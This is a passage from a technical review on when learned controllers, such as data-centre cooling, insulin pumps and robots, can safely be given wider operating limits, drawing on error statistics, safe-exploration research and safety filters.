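The rule governs which sensors can connect to automated pumps. The pump then needs its own conditions for taking control of each patient's insulin. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G automatically adjusts basal insulin, the steady background supply a person needs between meals.

FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for this pump describes an apparent contradiction. Wearers had to base changes to their own treatment on a finger-stick test, not the sensor's readings, yet the pump could use those same readings to adjust basal insulin.

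The size and duration of the action probably explain the difference. The pump can change the background rate again when new readings arrive, but nobody can remove a large dose once it is under the skin. So the same error can be acceptable for one kind of action and not for another. The data hall's half-degree limit rests on similar reasoning.

Medtronic's *About Auto Mode* explains that the pump normally targets 120 mg/dL. It sets the basal rate from sensor readings and the person's recent insulin needs, so it must gather 48 hours of insulin history before automatic control can begin. *Before using Auto Mode* also requires a finger-stick reading from the past 12 minutes to check the sensor. The user must calibrate a new sensor and wait 30 minutes before entering that reading. After the first day, the sensor needs calibrating at least every 12 hours.

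The pump must have a minimum amount of data before it can control insulin automatically, but the sensor's average error in that patient does not have to fall below a threshold. The pump uses the history to estimate how much insulin the person usually needs. Two ordinary days may include no episodes of severe low blood sugar, so they give little evidence about how the sensor would perform in one. The finger-stick test detects a sensor that is badly wrong at the time of the test.

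The pump gives up control in two steps. If it stops receiving sensor data, for example, it can switch to Safe Basal, a cautious background rate that does not depend on current readings. Medtronic's *Safe Basal* gives a limit of 90 minutes, after which the pump returns to Manual Mode if the problem continues. Changing the sensor also triggers Safe Basal for up to 90 minutes, so the pump does not rely on a sensor it has not yet calibrated.

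Medtronic's newer MiniMed 780G pump keeps the distinction between the pump's decisions and the wearer's. For one of its sensors, FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* still requires people in Manual Mode to base treatment changes on readings from a blood glucose meter.

### Winter storms and record weather

Grid operators forecast demand so that enough power stations are ready to meet it. In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott brought a sudden freeze to much of the eastern United States. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, had forecast a peak of about 127,000 MW for 23 December, but demand reached about 135,000 MW.

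The forecast was about 6 per cent too low, an error small enough to pass the data hall's first gate, but the shortfall was roughly the output of eight large nuclear reactors. The Californian forecast for the July 2024 heat wave also had an error that was small as a percentage but large in megawatts.

Elliott also reduced the capacity available to cover such an error. A joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) found that about 90,000 MW of generation was unexpectedly out of service at the worst point. PJM avoided cutting off customers, but operators farther south had to disconnect more than 5,000 MW of demand.

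The earlier calculations for the data hall assumed a constant 30 kW of spare cooling. Chillers lose capacity in very hot air, so a heat wave could reduce that margin as the cold did in Elliott. An error that the plant could absorb in May may be too large in July, even if the model is no less accurate.

Weather models offer a cleaner test of performance outside the training conditions. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) examined GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, three AI models that had beaten a leading physics-based model on many standard measures. For record heat, cold and wind, the physics-based model had smaller errors at nearly every forecast range. The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low during record heat and too high during record cold, and their errors grew as records were broken by wider margins.

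These AI models date from 2022 and 2023, so the result does not describe every current system. An experiment on tropical cyclones suggests a cause. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, 2025) trained versions of one AI model with and without data on the strongest storms (Categories 3 to 5). All the versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the version trained without these storms from anywhere in the world could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms.

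A version of the model trained without strong storms in one ocean basin still had some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This is a reason to include heat-wave records from similar plants in a cooling controller's training data. An operator could not tell from the controller's accuracy in ordinary weather whether those records were missing.

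### Power and delays in data centres

In data-centre studies, errors grew during sudden changes and at extreme values. None of the following studies used a model's measured error to decide how much control to release to it.

The closest match to the data hall's retrained model is in *A Physics-Aware Framework for Short-Term GPU Power Forecasting of AI Data Centers* by AlShaikh Saleh, Chawla and colleagues (2026). They forecast the power use of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, on a university supercomputer. They trained a simple forecasting model with added penalties for predictions that conflicted with the physics of heating or with how the chips limit their own power.

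For forecasts five minutes ahead, the additions slightly reduced the average error. MAPE fell by about 0.3 per cent of its original value, and mean squared error by about 0.2 per cent. But the model got worse at detecting throttling, the sudden drop in power when chips slow themselves down.

| Past data given to the model | Throttling events detected, original model | With physics added |
|---|---|---|
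| 4 hours | 61.9% | 44.4% |
| 6 hours | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| 8 hours | 71.1% | 66.9% |
| 10 hours | 80.2% | 71.4% |

The mean absolute error during throttling also rose in all four cases. A gate that compared average errors would have selected the new model, even though that model missed more of the sudden changes the researchers wanted to predict.

For forecasts 10 to 80 minutes ahead, the new model detected more throttling events in 15 of 16 comparisons. AlShaikh Saleh and colleagues suggest that the physics helps more over longer periods because heat takes time to build up. Detection rates do not count false alarms, so these gains are incomplete evidence of a better warning system. The choice between the two models depends on how far ahead the operator needs to act.

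*Thermal-Guided Ensemble Reinforcement Learning for Regime-Adaptive Short-Term GPU Power Forecasting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors by regime in data from the same supercomputer. The figures are average errors for forecasts one second ahead, as a percentage of mean power.

| Model | Idle | Busy | Power rising | Power falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.28% | 5.12% | 8.73% | 8.46% |
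| Transformer | 4.81% | 5.68% | 7.94% | 8.11% |
| TCN | 6.42% | 5.39% | 10.81% | 7.52% |
| Proposed method | 0.82% | 0.91% | 1.18% | 1.05% |

LSTM, Transformer and TCN are standard kinds of neural network. LSTM was the most accurate of them while the chips were idle or busy, so it would have the best average if power changed only occasionally. But Transformer was better when power was rising, and TCN when it was falling.

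The proposed method combines all three networks and appears to remove most of the difference between regimes, but that result needs checking. The paper reports an overall error of 1.32 per cent on the test data, which is higher than the method's error in any of the four regimes. If those regimes cover all the test data, the figures are inconsistent, because an average cannot be higher than every value that goes into it. The text also contains a leftover drafting note to confirm the evaluation period.

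A third study, *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), predicts the extremes directly, to limit how far a GPU's power spikes rise above its rated level. For each new program, the software finds the most similar program in a reference set and uses that program's behaviour to choose a maximum clock speed. The researchers tested it on 11 programs, leaving each out of the reference set in turn.

The target was to keep a chosen percentile of the spikes at or below 1.3 times the rated power. The average error was 4 per cent for the 90th percentile, 6 per cent for the 95th and 9 per cent for the 99th. An operator who based a guard band on the 4 per cent error would leave too little margin for the highest spikes.

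The change of percentile hardly affected most programs. Most of the increase came from a few programs that did not closely resemble any in the reference set. Jain and colleagues found that errors generally grew with the distance to the nearest known program, so the software could use that distance, unlike an average error, to warn operators about an unfamiliar program before running it.

In *ePACT*, Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also report large errors in individual cases. Their controller adjusts the number of active copies of an AI model and the clock speed of the GPUs, aiming to use an agreed amount of energy each hour while still answering requests on time. To choose a setting, it predicts when each request will finish.

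In a test on 97 requests, the weighted percentage error in response time was 4.15 per cent, and 84 predictions (87 per cent) were within 5 per cent of the measured time. A few predictions were far worse than the rest, and the 95th percentile of the individual errors was 14.74 per cent. Some gap between an average and a high percentile is normal, but if the errors had followed a bell curve with the same 95th percentile, only about half the predictions would have been within 5 per cent.

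Suppose a request has a 30-second deadline and the controller predicts it will finish in 27 seconds. If the prediction is 4.15 per cent below the actual time, the request takes about 28 seconds and meets the deadline. If the prediction is 14.74 per cent below, the request takes nearly 32 seconds and misses it.

The larger errors appeared when requests arrived continuously, as they do in real use. In an easier test with fixed batches of requests, the largest error among 18 requests was 3.12 per cent.

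The prediction errors seem to have done little harm to the service as a whole. In one hour-long comparison, 97.31 per cent of requests met their deadlines under the new controller and 97.30 per cent under the standard system running at full capacity. Each deadline was at least two and a half times as long as the request would take on its own, so a prediction could often be wrong by 15 per cent without making a request late. The controller also measured its energy use and chose again at regular intervals, which limited how long it acted on any one bad prediction.

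## Does the error measured before limits are relaxed still hold afterwards?

The measured error may still hold after the limits are relaxed, but this cannot be confirmed in advance. Engineers validate the model on data collected under the old limits, and relaxing them lets the controller operate where data are scarce. Engineers cannot collect validation data from the wider range without allowing some operation there, so they get most of the evidence for relaxing the limits after they have relaxed them.

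In the drift experiment by Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues, the error grew because pumps and valves wore out. Relaxing a limit can raise the error even if the plant doesn't change, because the controller then runs the plant in new conditions. *Beyond Constant Parameters* (2025), a paper on learned models for predictive control, lists this among the main limitations of its method. One controller generates the training data and another uses the resulting model, so the conditions in operation drift from those in the data.

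### From half a degree to two degrees

In the data hall, the model passes its second gate on data from hours when the setpoint was between 20 and 20.5 °C. The controller may then choose 22 °C. Suppose the servers' own fans speed up in warmer air and add 10 kW of heat for every degree above 20 °C, but the model has not learned this.

At 20.5 °C the omission makes the model underestimate a 250 kW demand by 5 kW, or about 2 per cent, which is easy to miss among its other errors. At 22 °C the underestimate is 20 kW. On a hot afternoon that uses up two thirds of the plant's 30 kW of spare capacity, and a further underestimate of 2.4 per cent uses up the rest.

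The narrow stage provides only a little evidence about the fans. Suppose the controller spent half of that stage's 1,500 hours at 20 °C and half at 20.5 °C, and other influences scatter demand around the prediction with a standard deviation of 15 kW. If the hours were independent, engineers could estimate the effect of half a degree with a standard error of about 0.8 kW. If the errors have an autocorrelation of 0.9 and the setpoint changes only every few days, the 1,500 hours provide as much information as about 79 independent hours, and the standard error is 3.4 kW. Extrapolating to a 2 °C change multiplies the standard error by four, to 13.5 kW. The 95 per cent interval then extends about 26 kW either side of the estimate, which is nearly as large as the whole reserve.

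Even that calculation assumes that the effect is linear. If the fans ran at constant speed up to 21 °C and sped up only above it, data from the narrow stage would show no trace of the effect. The controller also sets warmer setpoints when it predicts low demand, so the warm hours in the log are mostly hours of low demand, which makes the effects of temperature and demand hard to separate.

The running average would be slow to show the problem. Suppose the MAPE was 4.5 per cent over the first 2,000 hours and is 8 per cent at the new setpoints. The average over all hours since installation would take another 333 hours, about two weeks, to rise back to 5 per cent.

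### Conditions the model has never met

The simplest way for error to grow is for the plant to enter states that the records do not cover. Zhang (2026) tested this in detail in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted in a Self-Driving Microfluidics Laboratory?*, a study of models that predict the size of droplets formed in tiny channels, for laboratories where software chooses each experiment. He used six public datasets rather than new experiments, and hid whole groups of results from the models, such as every result for one device.

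The table shows the error on three kinds of test data. The last column gives the share of results that fell within intervals meant to contain 90 per cent of them.

| Test data | MAPE | Results within the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows from the training dataset | 5.3% | 91% |
| Results from other published studies | 11.0% | 55% |
| A surfactant absent from the training data (second dataset) | 19.8% | 45% |

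A surfactant is a soap-like additive that affects how droplets form. In the last test, each of the model's four inputs stayed within its training range, so a simple range check accepted all 87 rows. The relationship between the inputs and droplet size had changed, but the inputs did not show it. In the data hall, a range check would detect a setpoint of 22 °C, but not a customer's installation of servers with different fans.

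Zhang found no standard factor by which an engineer could multiply the old error to allow for new conditions. In two droplet datasets, unseen fluids raised the error to 1.3 and 1.9 times the reference, and unseen devices, which also carried new fluids, raised it to about 5 times. In a dataset on drug-carrying particles, the error on unseen groups was lower than the reference, but that reference was already 41 per cent because it came from testing the model on papers it had not seen.

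A new device or surfactant is a bigger change than 1.5 °C of supply air, so these multiples don't show how large the effect would be in a data hall. The choice of test data still matters there. Most randomly chosen validation hours closely resemble hours in the training data, so engineers could instead fit the model to hours below 20.3 °C and test it on the warmer ones. Zhang found that holding out whole groups in this way predicted the effect of a new chemistry reasonably well but understated the effect of a new device or laboratory.

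### The controller can seek out the model's mistakes

A controller searches for the option that looks best rather than sampling at random, and an option can look best because the model is wrong about it. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues warn in *Mismatched No More* (2021) that a learning controller may seek out the small fraction of states where an otherwise accurate model makes mistakes.

Suppose the data hall has a second model, which predicts the temperature of the hottest air entering any server. The controller picks the setpoint that uses the least power among those the model predicts will keep this air below 27 °C.

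| Setpoint | Relative cooling power | Predicted hottest air | Actual hottest air | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0 °C | 100 | 24.0 °C | 24.1 °C | 0.1 °C |
| 20.5 °C | 96 | 24.6 °C | 24.5 °C | 0.1 °C |
| 21.0 °C | 92 | 25.2 °C | 25.3 °C | 0.1 °C |
| 21.5 °C | 88 | 25.8 °C | 26.0 °C | 0.2 °C |
| 22.0 °C | 85 | 26.4 °C | 27.9 °C | 1.5 °C |

Under narrow control, the controller can use only the settings in the first two rows, and the measured error is 0.1 °C. Averaged over all five settings, the error is only 0.4 °C. But once all five settings are available, the controller chooses 22 °C every time, so the error in operation is 1.5 °C and the air breaks the limit.

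If the model had erred in the other direction and predicted 29.4 °C, the controller would have rejected 22 °C, and the hall would have wasted some energy without the mistake ever appearing in the log. The search therefore selects for dangerous errors over harmless ones.

A wider range makes this worse even if the model is equally accurate everywhere. Suppose the setpoints are 0.1 °C apart and equally good in reality, and the model's errors for them are independent and normally distributed. The largest error in a setpoint's favour then averages 1.27 standard deviations across the 6 setpoints from 20 to 20.5 °C, and 1.89 across the 21 setpoints from 20 to 22 °C. It would average about 4.4 across the roughly 100,000 combinations that the controller of Luo and colleagues sampled. Real errors for neighbouring settings are similar, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it still grows with the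 number of distinct options.

*Verify, Augment, Improve* (Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk for a hospital robot that adjusts its own speed and workload. A fast learned model predicts whether the robot will complete its mission in each configuration. If the model rejects a good configuration, the robot makes an unnecessary change, but if it approves a bad one, the battery may run out and leave a patient unattended.

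### Small errors can build up over a forecast

The data hall's demand model predicts an hour ahead in a single jump. Many controllers, including the one by Abera and Chen, plan several steps ahead, and a model that works in steps starts each prediction from the previous one. If such a model predicts air temperature in five-minute steps and is 0.1 °C too low each time, it could be 1.2 °C too low after an hour. The total error may be smaller or larger, depending on whether the system damps or amplifies errors.

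A gate that scores single steps would record an error of 0.1 °C, but would not measure how errors build up over successive steps. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) names this build-up as one reason why accurate models can produce poor decisions, since developers typically train them to minimise one-step error.

Relaxing the limits makes the problem worse. Even a bad forecast stays close to recorded conditions when the range is half a degree, but with a range of 2 °C the first few steps can take the plan outside those conditions. The model then has to predict every later step from a state unlike those it was trained on.

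### Accurate predictions can go with poor control

Training a model to predict well does not guarantee that a controller using it will perform well. Researchers call this general problem objective mismatch, a term Lambert, Amos and colleagues introduced in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, and compared each model's predictive score with how well a controller performed using it. Better predictions tended to go with better control on data from expert runs, but this trend broke down on data that covered more of the possible states.

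They also showed that a model can become much worse for control without becoming worse at prediction. They took a cart model whose controller scored 176 and adjusted about 1 per cent of its parameters to make control worse while keeping the predictions good. The controller's score fell to 98, while the model's predictive score on validation data improved slightly. Ordinary training is not designed to find such a model, but a gate based on prediction error would pass both versions.

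A newer experiment, Pagadala's *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (2026), identifies a likely cause. It simulated 64 nerve cells that fire in response to light. A controller used a neural network to predict the next firing rate and adjusted the light to reach a target rate. The cells' sensitivity to light varied between simulations, and the network did not receive this value as an input. Pagadala compared networks trained for up to 900 passes through the data with networks trained for up to 10,000.

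| | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction error (RMSE) | 1.61–1.85 Hz | 1.39–1.40 Hz |
| Control error, sensitivity 0.6 | 1.63 Hz | 1.64 Hz |
| Control error, sensitivity 1.0 | 1.31 Hz | 1.89 Hz |
| Control error, sensitivity 1.4 | 2.61 Hz | 4.47 Hz |

Longer training improved the predictions but made control worse, especially in the most sensitive cells. In follow-up tests on 60 saved versions of the network, the correlation between validation error and control error was 0.81 at a sensitivity of 0.6 and −0.08 at 1.4. At the higher sensitivity, validation error was practically useless for predicting which version would control best.

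Pagadala traces this to the network's estimate of the cells' sensitivity to light. That estimate changed much less than the true sensitivity did, so the controller used the wrong amount of light. When he gave the network a running estimate of the sensitivity, longer training improved both prediction and control. With much more random noise in the cells, the differences almost disappeared. He studied only one kind of simulated system and presents his explanation as an interpretation, not a general law.

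Like the models that Luo and colleagues fitted to historical records, the data hall's model could score well while learning little about a setpoint that had hardly moved.

The mismatch between prediction accuracy and control performance also appears in physical equipment. In *Structured Residual Dynamics Augmented Predictive Control for Indirect Drone-Ball Manipulation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a tethered drone to tilt a beam and roll a ball along it. They tested two corrections to a physics model, a general neural network and a simpler formula for friction and the local slope of the beam. The neural network predicted recorded motion more accurately, but the controller using the formula was more accurate overall and more reliable. Compared with physics alone, the formula cut the average error in following a moving target by 37.2 per cent.

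Some researchers respond by training the model for the control task. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) trains a building model to predict until its validation error stops falling, then trains the model and controller together. Eysenbach and colleagues also train both towards a single goal. A model trained this way may give better control despite a higher MAPE, so a gate based on MAPE could reject the better controller.

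### Handing over on a schedule

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of what can happen during a gradual handover. Its controllers blend two actions, one from a trusted safe controller and one from a learned controller:

action = λ × safe action + (1 − λ) × learned action

At λ = 1 the safe controller has full control, and at λ = 0 the learned one does. In one set of trials with an existing method, AdaLam, the team started λ near 1 and lowered it on a schedule. Operation was safe at first, but violations became frequent as λ fell. The learned controller could still learn simple tasks this way, such as balancing a pole. In more complex tasks, the violations produced so much uninformative data that it could not settle on a good strategy.

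The schedule was based on training time, not measured error, so the result does not show that an error-based gate would fail. The learned controllers also chose actions directly, without a model that predicts how the system will respond, so there was no validation error to base a gate on. The trials do show that experience gathered under a safe controller may not prepare a learned one to act alone.

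The team's own method, AutoSafe, sets λ by how close the system is to a limit at that moment:

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

Here m is the safety margin, which falls from 1 well inside the limits to 0 at the boundary, and p controls how late the safe controller steps in. If p is 5, the safe controller has 8 per cent of the weight at a margin of 0.5, 36 per cent at 0.2 and all of it at 0. The software learns p during training.

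AutoSafe had no violations in four simulated tasks, each repeated five times. A version of AdaLam that learned its own weight averaged about 47,000 violations when flying a simulated drone and 961 when steering a four-legged robot. AutoSafe's result in the blood glucose task is weaker evidence of safety, because the permitted range was 10 to 1,000 around a normal level of 138, so a patient could come to serious harm without it counting as a violation. Cao and colleagues also needed a model of each system to design the safe controller, and they note that an inaccurate model could affect performance.

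### Tight limits can starve the model of data

Keeping the limits tight for longer doesn't help much, because more hours at 20.5 °C add little information about what happens at 22 °C. Passing the gate can therefore require evidence that the current stage cannot produce.

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) measured the effect in a simulation. The software steered an object around a bounded area with a turbulent patch, and learned to predict the probability that a set of steering commands would keep the object inside. It could try new commands only if it was confident enough that the object would stay inside and return to the start. After 1,000 rounds, the team tested the software's predictions on commands from the whole range.

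| Required probability of staying inside | Mean squared error of the predicted probability |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| No requirement | 0.002 |

The strict requirements limited the software to a small set of commands, and it learned little about the others. Brogat-Motte and colleagues add that exploration can stop when it reaches commands whose safety is close to the threshold.

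The error of 0.70 in the first row is less serious than it looks. A model that always answered 50 per cent would have a squared error of at most 0.25, so the predictions were far off in a consistent direction. The software's estimates fall towards zero where it has no data, so it was probably treating many safe commands as dangerous, which wastes opportunities but does not cause accidents. The test also covered commands that the strict versions would never have tried, so it does not show that those versions predicted badly within their own limits.

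Even so, a model's training data can be too narrow. When Lambert and colleagues trained cart models only on states very close to the ideal path, control got worse because the models failed when the cart strayed from it. A model trained on data from a hall that never leaves a narrow band of setpoints could have the same weakness and still have an excellent MAPE.

### When a rough model is enough

A large error in the model does not always matter. *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (Building Energy Research Laboratory, 2025) reports that Matthew Kerr and Bianca Howard of Columbia University trained heating controllers on four simulations of the same test house. Differences in insulation and air leakage put the simulations' rates of heat loss roughly 30 per cent apart, yet all four controllers kept the real house within 1 °C of the target temperature.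 The house also stored more heat than any of the simulations assumed, which changed how fast it warmed up but did not impair the control.

Feedback probably explains much of this. A controller that measures a low room temperature can add heat even if its simulation modelled the walls wrongly, and a house warms slowly enough for the correction to work. The simulations also covered the whole range of heating actions, so the controllers' training included every action, though in an imperfect model of the house. A model fitted to a narrow band of setpoints has no training data outside that band.

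The researchers caution that accuracy may matter more for other tasks, such as shifting electricity use to cheaper hours or reducing it when the grid is short of power. Those tasks require the controller to heat or cool in advance, and a wrong forecast may not show until it is too late to correct. In the data hall, feedback can correct a warm room on a mild night, but on a hot afternoon with no spare cooling the controller may be unable to do so.

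### Trying the wider range before granting it

Engineers can measure the model's error in the wider range by running brief trials there before allowing the controller to operate in it continuously. In the data hall, they could raise the setpoint to 21 °C for two hours at a time, with an operator watching and the fallback controller ready to restore 20 °C. Before each trial, the model would predict how much the change will alter the cooling demand, and afterwards the engineers would compare the prediction with the measured change.

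Scoring the change in power tests how well the model predicts the setpoint's effect, which ordinary MAPE barely measures. Suppose normal variation makes each measured change uncertain by 10 kW. Averaging 16 independent trials reduces that uncertainty to 2.5 kW. If the model omits the fans' 10 kW per degree, its error on a one-degree change is four times the uncertainty of the average, which makes it easy to detect.

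The MAPE for the trials needs to be calculated separately, because sixteen two-hour trials add only 32 hours to the 2,000 already recorded. If the MAPE was 8 per cent during the trials and 4.5 per cent before them, the combined figure would be 4.6 per cent, and the model would still pass the second gate.

If the controller schedules the trials, it will pick hours that it predicts will be easy. Picking start times at random from a list of safe periods avoids this. The engineers can also compare the errors in these random trials with the errors for settings that the controller chose. If the controller's settings consistently run hotter than predicted and the random trials do not, the controller is probably exploiting the model's mistakes.

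A few measurements in new conditions can also correct a model. Zhang tested how often up to 20 measurements would bring the error back to within 1.25 times its reference value. This worked for 94 per cent of the groups with a new chemistry, but only 40 per cent of those with a new device. The 94 per cent falls to 27 per cent if target errors smaller than the scatter between repeated measurements are counted as unreachable. Short trials may therefore be enough to correct a model for slightly warmer air, but they are less likely to be enough for a hall with different equipment.

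If even a short trial is too risky, a detailed simulator can check the controller's choices. In the system by Benecchi and colleagues, a slower but more accurate simulator checks each configuration the fast model has chosen. If their results differ, the software generates new training examples near that point and retrains the model. The check runs in the background, so it usually improves later decisions rather than stopping the one under review. To use this check as a gate, engineers could run it during shadow mode, on proposals the controller has not carried out. The result would depend on the simulator being accurate at 22 °C, which in the data hall requires it to include the fans.

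Trials at 21 °C give only weak evidence about 22 °C if the fans speed up sharply between the two temperatures, so the engineers would have to repeat the trials at each new step and in hot weather. The safest time for a trial is a cool night in March, when the plant has plenty of spare capacity, but a trial then is also the least useful for predicting what will happen on a July afternoon.

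## Can limits be relaxed on an error bound instead of an average?

Limits can be relaxed based on an error bound, which is a value the prediction error will not exceed, either always or with a stated probability. A bound accounts for the hours with large errors, which an average hides. But the bound is usually much larger than the average, so using it gives the model less control, and it is valid only if its assumptions are true.

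### From a one-step error to a guard band

To allow for errors that build up over a multi-step plan, engineers need ε, the largest error the model can make in one step, and L, the largest factor by which the system can multiply the difference between two states in one step. If L is 1.1, two identical halls that start 1 °C apart are at most 1.1 °C apart one step later.

After one step, the prediction is wrong by at most ε. During the next step the system can stretch that error to L × ε, and the model can add another ε. Repeating this for N steps gives:

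deviation ≤ ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(N−1)) = ε × (L^N − 1) / (L − 1)

Suppose the data hall's temperature model predicts in five-minute steps, with ε = 0.2 °C and L = 1.1. A 10-step plan needs a guard band of 0.2 × 15.9, or about 3.2 °C. If the engineers used the model's mean error of 0.05 °C instead, they would get 0.8 °C, a quarter of what they need.

The guard band determines which setpoints the controller may use. In the earlier example, the model predicted that the hottest air entering a server would be 24.0 °C at a setpoint of 20 °C, and 0.6 °C warmer for each half degree added to the setpoint. With a band of 0.8 °C, the prediction must stay below 26.2 °C, so the controller may go up to 21.5 °C. With a band of 3.2 °C, the prediction must stay below 23.8 °C, which rules out even the fallback controller's setpoint of 20 °C.

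A bound this large is useless, and the reason is mostly L:

| L | Guard band for 10 steps | Guard band for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 °C | 1.8 °C |
| 1.0 | 2.0 °C | 4.0 °C |
| 1.1 | 3.2 °C | 11.5 °C |
| 1.2 | 5.2 °C | 37.3 °C |

If L is below 1, differences shrink on their own and the band levels off, at 2.0 °C in the first row. If L is above 1, the band grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Feedback can lower L, because a controller that corrects each deviation as it appears leaves less of it to grow. With L at 0.9, the engineers could release setpoints directly on ε:

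| Setpoint | Gap between predicted air and 27 °C | Largest ε that permits it |
|---|---|---|
| 20.5 °C | 2.4 °C | 0.37 °C |
| 21.0 °C | 1.8 °C | 0.28 °C |
| 21.5 °C | 1.2 °C | 0.18 °C |
| 22.0 °C | 0.6 °C | 0.09 °C |

Neither number is easy to establish. The largest error in last week's log is not a bound, because if errors arrive in no particular order, there is an even chance that next week will contain a larger one. If the system's random noise follows a bell curve, no largest error exists, because the curve has no end. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, therefore require the system to stay within its limits with a set probability at each step. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, since a requirement of 99 per cent in each hour would allow the data hall to exceed its limits in about 88 hours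 a year.

Measurements can also understate L, since the steepest response may occur in conditions nobody has tried. If the engineers used 1.05 and the true value was 1.1, they would calculate a 20-step band of 6.6 °C when it should be 11.5 °C.

### A separate bound for each setting

A single ε applies the worst error found anywhere to every setting. A Gaussian process avoids this because it is a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation, σ, for each setting. σ is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. Engineers treat the prediction plus or minus β × σ as the range of possible outcomes, where β sets the level of caution.

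The next table shows how this could work in the data hall, with β = 2 and invented values of σ. At the start, the hall has run only at 20 and 20.5 °C.

| Setpoint | Predicted hottest air | Upper limit at first | Upper limit after a week at 21 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5 °C | 24.6 °C | 24.8 °C | 24.8 °C |
| 21.0 °C | 25.2 °C | 26.2 °C | 25.4 °C |
| 21.5 °C | 25.8 °C | 27.4 °C | 26.8 °C |
| 22.0 °C | 26.4 °C | 28.6 °C | 28.0 °C |

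The controller may use a setpoint only if its upper limit is below 27 °C. This rule allows 21 °C at first and, after a week of measurements there, 21.5 °C. The permitted range grows outwards from the data, whereas a gate based on average error can allow settings far from any data.

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for how large β has to be:

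β = B + 4λ × √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here λ describes the measurement noise, γ is the most that a data set of the current size could reveal about the system, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. B limits how complicated the model's unknown error can be. If B is large enough, the intervals hold at every point, for as long as the system runs, with probability at least 1 − δ. But the engineers have to supply B, and measurements cannot prove that it is large enough. In their experiments, Koller and colleagues set β to 2 because the theoretical value can be too cautious, so the probability in the proof does not apply to those experiments.

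This can go wrong in the earlier data hall example, where the model's temperature predictions were 0.2 °C too low at a setpoint of 21.5 °C but 1.5 °C too low at 22 °C. After a week at 21.5 °C, a Gaussian process that assumes errors change smoothly might give a σ of 0.25 °C for a setpoint of 22 °C. The upper bound on the air temperature would then be 26.9 °C, so the controller could use that setpoint, although the air would actually reach 27.9 °C.

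### A safe set and a way back

A system can be within its limits now and still be certain to break them a minute later, like a car approaching a wall too fast to stop. Koller and colleagues therefore also require a safe set, which is a group of states from which a backup controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. At each step, their controller does the following:

1. It looks for a short sequence of actions and calculates the whole region in which the system could be after each one.
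2. It accepts the sequence only if every region lies within the limits and the last one lies inside the safe set.
3. It carries out the first action, measures the result and plans again.
4. If it cannot find a new acceptable sequence, it continues with the old one, which leads back to the safe set and the backup controller.

As data accumulate, the regions shrink, so the controller can move further from the safe set and still show that it can return. Longer plans help only up to a point. When the team used this method to explore a simulated pendulum balanced upright, one-step plans could hardly leave the safe set, and four-step plans gathered the most information. With five steps, the final region was often too large to fit inside the safe set.

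In the main test, a simulated cart had to carry an upright pole along a rail and stop 0.4 metres before the end. The controller started with no data and learned over eight attempts, and the team repeated this six times. They compared the controller with one that also allowed for uncertainty but had no plan for returning to safety. The cost measures how far the cart was from its goal during the last attempt, averaged over successful runs.

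| Steps planned towards the goal | Failures, no return plan | Failures, with return plan | Cost, no return plan | Cost, with return plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | Over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The return plan prevented every crash. It raised the cost by only 7 per cent with the longest planning horizon, but quadrupled it with a 10-step horizon. Each row covers 48 attempts, so by the zero-failure formula the failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, and the attempts were not independent because each model carried over from one attempt to the next.

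Koller and colleagues designed the backup controller from the cart's true equations, which they withheld from the learned model. This is the weak point of the experiment, because engineers at a real plant do not have the true equations of their system.

### Filtering another controller's actions

A predictive safety filter separates safety from the rest of the control problem. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, place one between a system and any controller, learned or human. The filter looks for a return plan that begins with the proposed action. If it finds one, the action goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest action that has a return plan.

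The simulated task was to swing a hanging pendulum up to 180 degrees without passing 185. The safe set was slow movement within 30 degrees of straight down, and the backup controller did nothing, since gravity and friction keep a pendulum that starts there within its limits. This backup is easier to trust than one calculated from a model. The closest equivalent in the data hall is to restore 20 °C, but that works only while the plant has enough capacity, which it would not have if a chiller broke on a hot afternoon, just when the controller would need the backup.

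The filter's margins follow the same formula as the guard band, with a factor below 1 in place of L because feedback shrinks deviations. Wabersich and Zeilinger used a factor of about 0.995 and an ε equal to 2 per cent of each limit, which they chose by running simulations rather than deriving them from data. Ten steps ahead, the margin takes about 20 per cent off every limit, so planned angles have to stay below 149 degrees instead of 185. The margin keeps growing with the length of the plan, and a plan of more than 57 steps would have no permitted angles left. The filter planned 20 steps.

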